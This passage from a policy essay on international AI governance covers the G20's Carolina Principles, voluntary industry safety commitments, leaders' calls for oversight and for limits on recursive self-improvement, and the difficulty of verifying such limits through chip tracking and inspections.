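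The Miami summit could make Burnham's task harder. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 country had endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". The non-binding principles encourage governments to write rules for particular sectors, avoid creating new AI regulators, and consider the downsides of delaying new products. Business Standard reports that China was among the backers and that the leaders were due to adopt the principles formally in Miami. Burnham would then begin his presidency just after the G20 had agreed to avoid the kind of body that the Commons business committee wants.

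The compact and the principles are technically compatible, since independent experts could check developers without a new regulator. But this would push Burnham towards a voluntary agreement, which is roughly what already exists. On 9 November Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies signed a text in Paris supporting independent evaluation, including for loss of control. They promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

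British officials seem to know how delicate this is. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". It says that Burnham will probably avoid any major announcement in Miami and start private talks instead. It also compares him to Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation. But Brown was negotiating after the 2008 crash, when every member had already lost a great deal of money.

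The timetable is also long given how fast this technology is advancing. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold in the year before the Manchester summit. If open-weight models remain four months behind closed models, those of November 2027 would match the closed models of July 2027. Burnham told MPs that the world couldn't wait for the summit before acting, according to The Straits Times.

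### Calls to limit recursive self-improvement

Other leaders have asked for more than voluntary standards. On 21 September, 22 of them signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. They want three things:

- developers to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who have enough access;
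- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, likened the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

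The US, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the request is to companies. According to mitk.am, Burnham's government wants more cooperation but worries that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House.

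The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or to limit recursive self-improvement. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, thinks they should have gone further. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he calls their proposals "excellent first steps" but wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. He notes that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged the same.

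A good argument for a limit of this kind is that it would address the cause of the risk, whereas a test examines a model that already exists. AISI's directors are worried about what may happen while AI systems are building the next model. If each generation arrived faster than testers could study it, they would always be reporting on a model that its developer had already replaced.

LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes that Britain outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, make AISI the regulator, and lead negotiations for an international ban. A British ban would stop very little by itself, because Britain lacks the infrastructure to build superintelligence. Its value would be as an example to other countries. It would also turn AISI from an adviser that companies help voluntarily into a body that could prosecute them.

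AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks a new treaty is the wrong priority. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would rather have the EU and the US enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

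He is probably right about the timing. In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on firm limits for AI by the end of 2026. Burnham's compact, if it succeeds, would come almost a year after that deadline. But existing law mostly punishes harm after it has happened, which helps little if the harm is irreversible.

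### Objections to global rules

Trump has ruled out American participation in global AI agreements, which mitk.am describes as a heavy blow to Burnham's plans. This is partly because he fears losing a race with China, but his officials also make a more general argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the G20 meeting in North Carolina that policymakers shouldn't treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". On this view, laws on medicine, finance and hacking already cover most of what AI can do, and a global regulator would cause delay without adding much safety.

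At the same meeting, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than theoretical harm. That is sensible advice for a technology with many harmless uses. The break-in at the Australian health portal was an actual harm that crossed a border, so even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy have reason to support fast reporting between countries.

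Critics also have reason to worry about who would run a global institution. It could have the same problems as a national security agency, with fewer courts and voters to restrain it. Countries without frontier developers would have little to lose by voting for strict limits, which would mostly burden two countries that could ignore the vote.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

A limit on recursive self-improvement would have to define the term, which has no obvious boundary. Programmers have used software to write better software for decades. The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to come through many small, compounding advances in models, tools and the ways agents work together. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement apart from routine development.

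A treaty that barred AI from leading more than half of a company's research would be hard to enforce. Companies would have to measure that share themselves, as Anthropic did for its 26 per cent figure, and another company could measure the same work differently and report half as much. A compulsory waiting period like the one Amodei has suggested would be easier to check because it depends on dates, though inspectors would still need access to the company's internal records.

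Governments would also have to know that others were keeping to the limit. Anthropic has warned, according to Samaa TV, that a bad actor could secretly race ahead during a coordinated slowdown if there were no way to verify it. The example of nuclear inspections is only partly encouraging, because the IAEA can count uranium, which is scarce and hard to move unnoticed. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that private data centres, scattered computing power and research on algorithms are far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

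Some parts of the problem are easier than others:

| What inspectors need to know | How they might find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the advanced chips are | Sales records, shipment checks and chips that report their location | Moderate |
| Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Hardware that records the type of work, or inspectors on site | High |
| Whether AI or people are directing the research | Company records, interviews and inspectors on site | Very high |

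Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend location checks and chip inventories to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. A treaty could use the same tools. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could make a deal between the US and China verifiable. Neither method would detect a company that made better use of chips it had already declared.

Inspectors are also less likely to catch a secret project that finishes quickly. If they visited every three months and had a 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden project each time, they would catch a two-year project about 94 per cent of the time, but a six-month project only 51 per cent of the time. If AI makes research faster, secret projects will need less time, so inspectors would have to visit more often or stay permanently.

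Permanent inspectors are now a plausible idea because Amodei and Altman have both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Staff from national institutes would suit the job, since they already know the models' behavior and safeguards. But an American inspector at OpenAI would do little to reassure the Chinese government, and the US government would be alarmed if the inspector were Chinese. Both governments would need evidence they could trust without relying on each other's officials, and the hardware that might provide it is still at the research stage.
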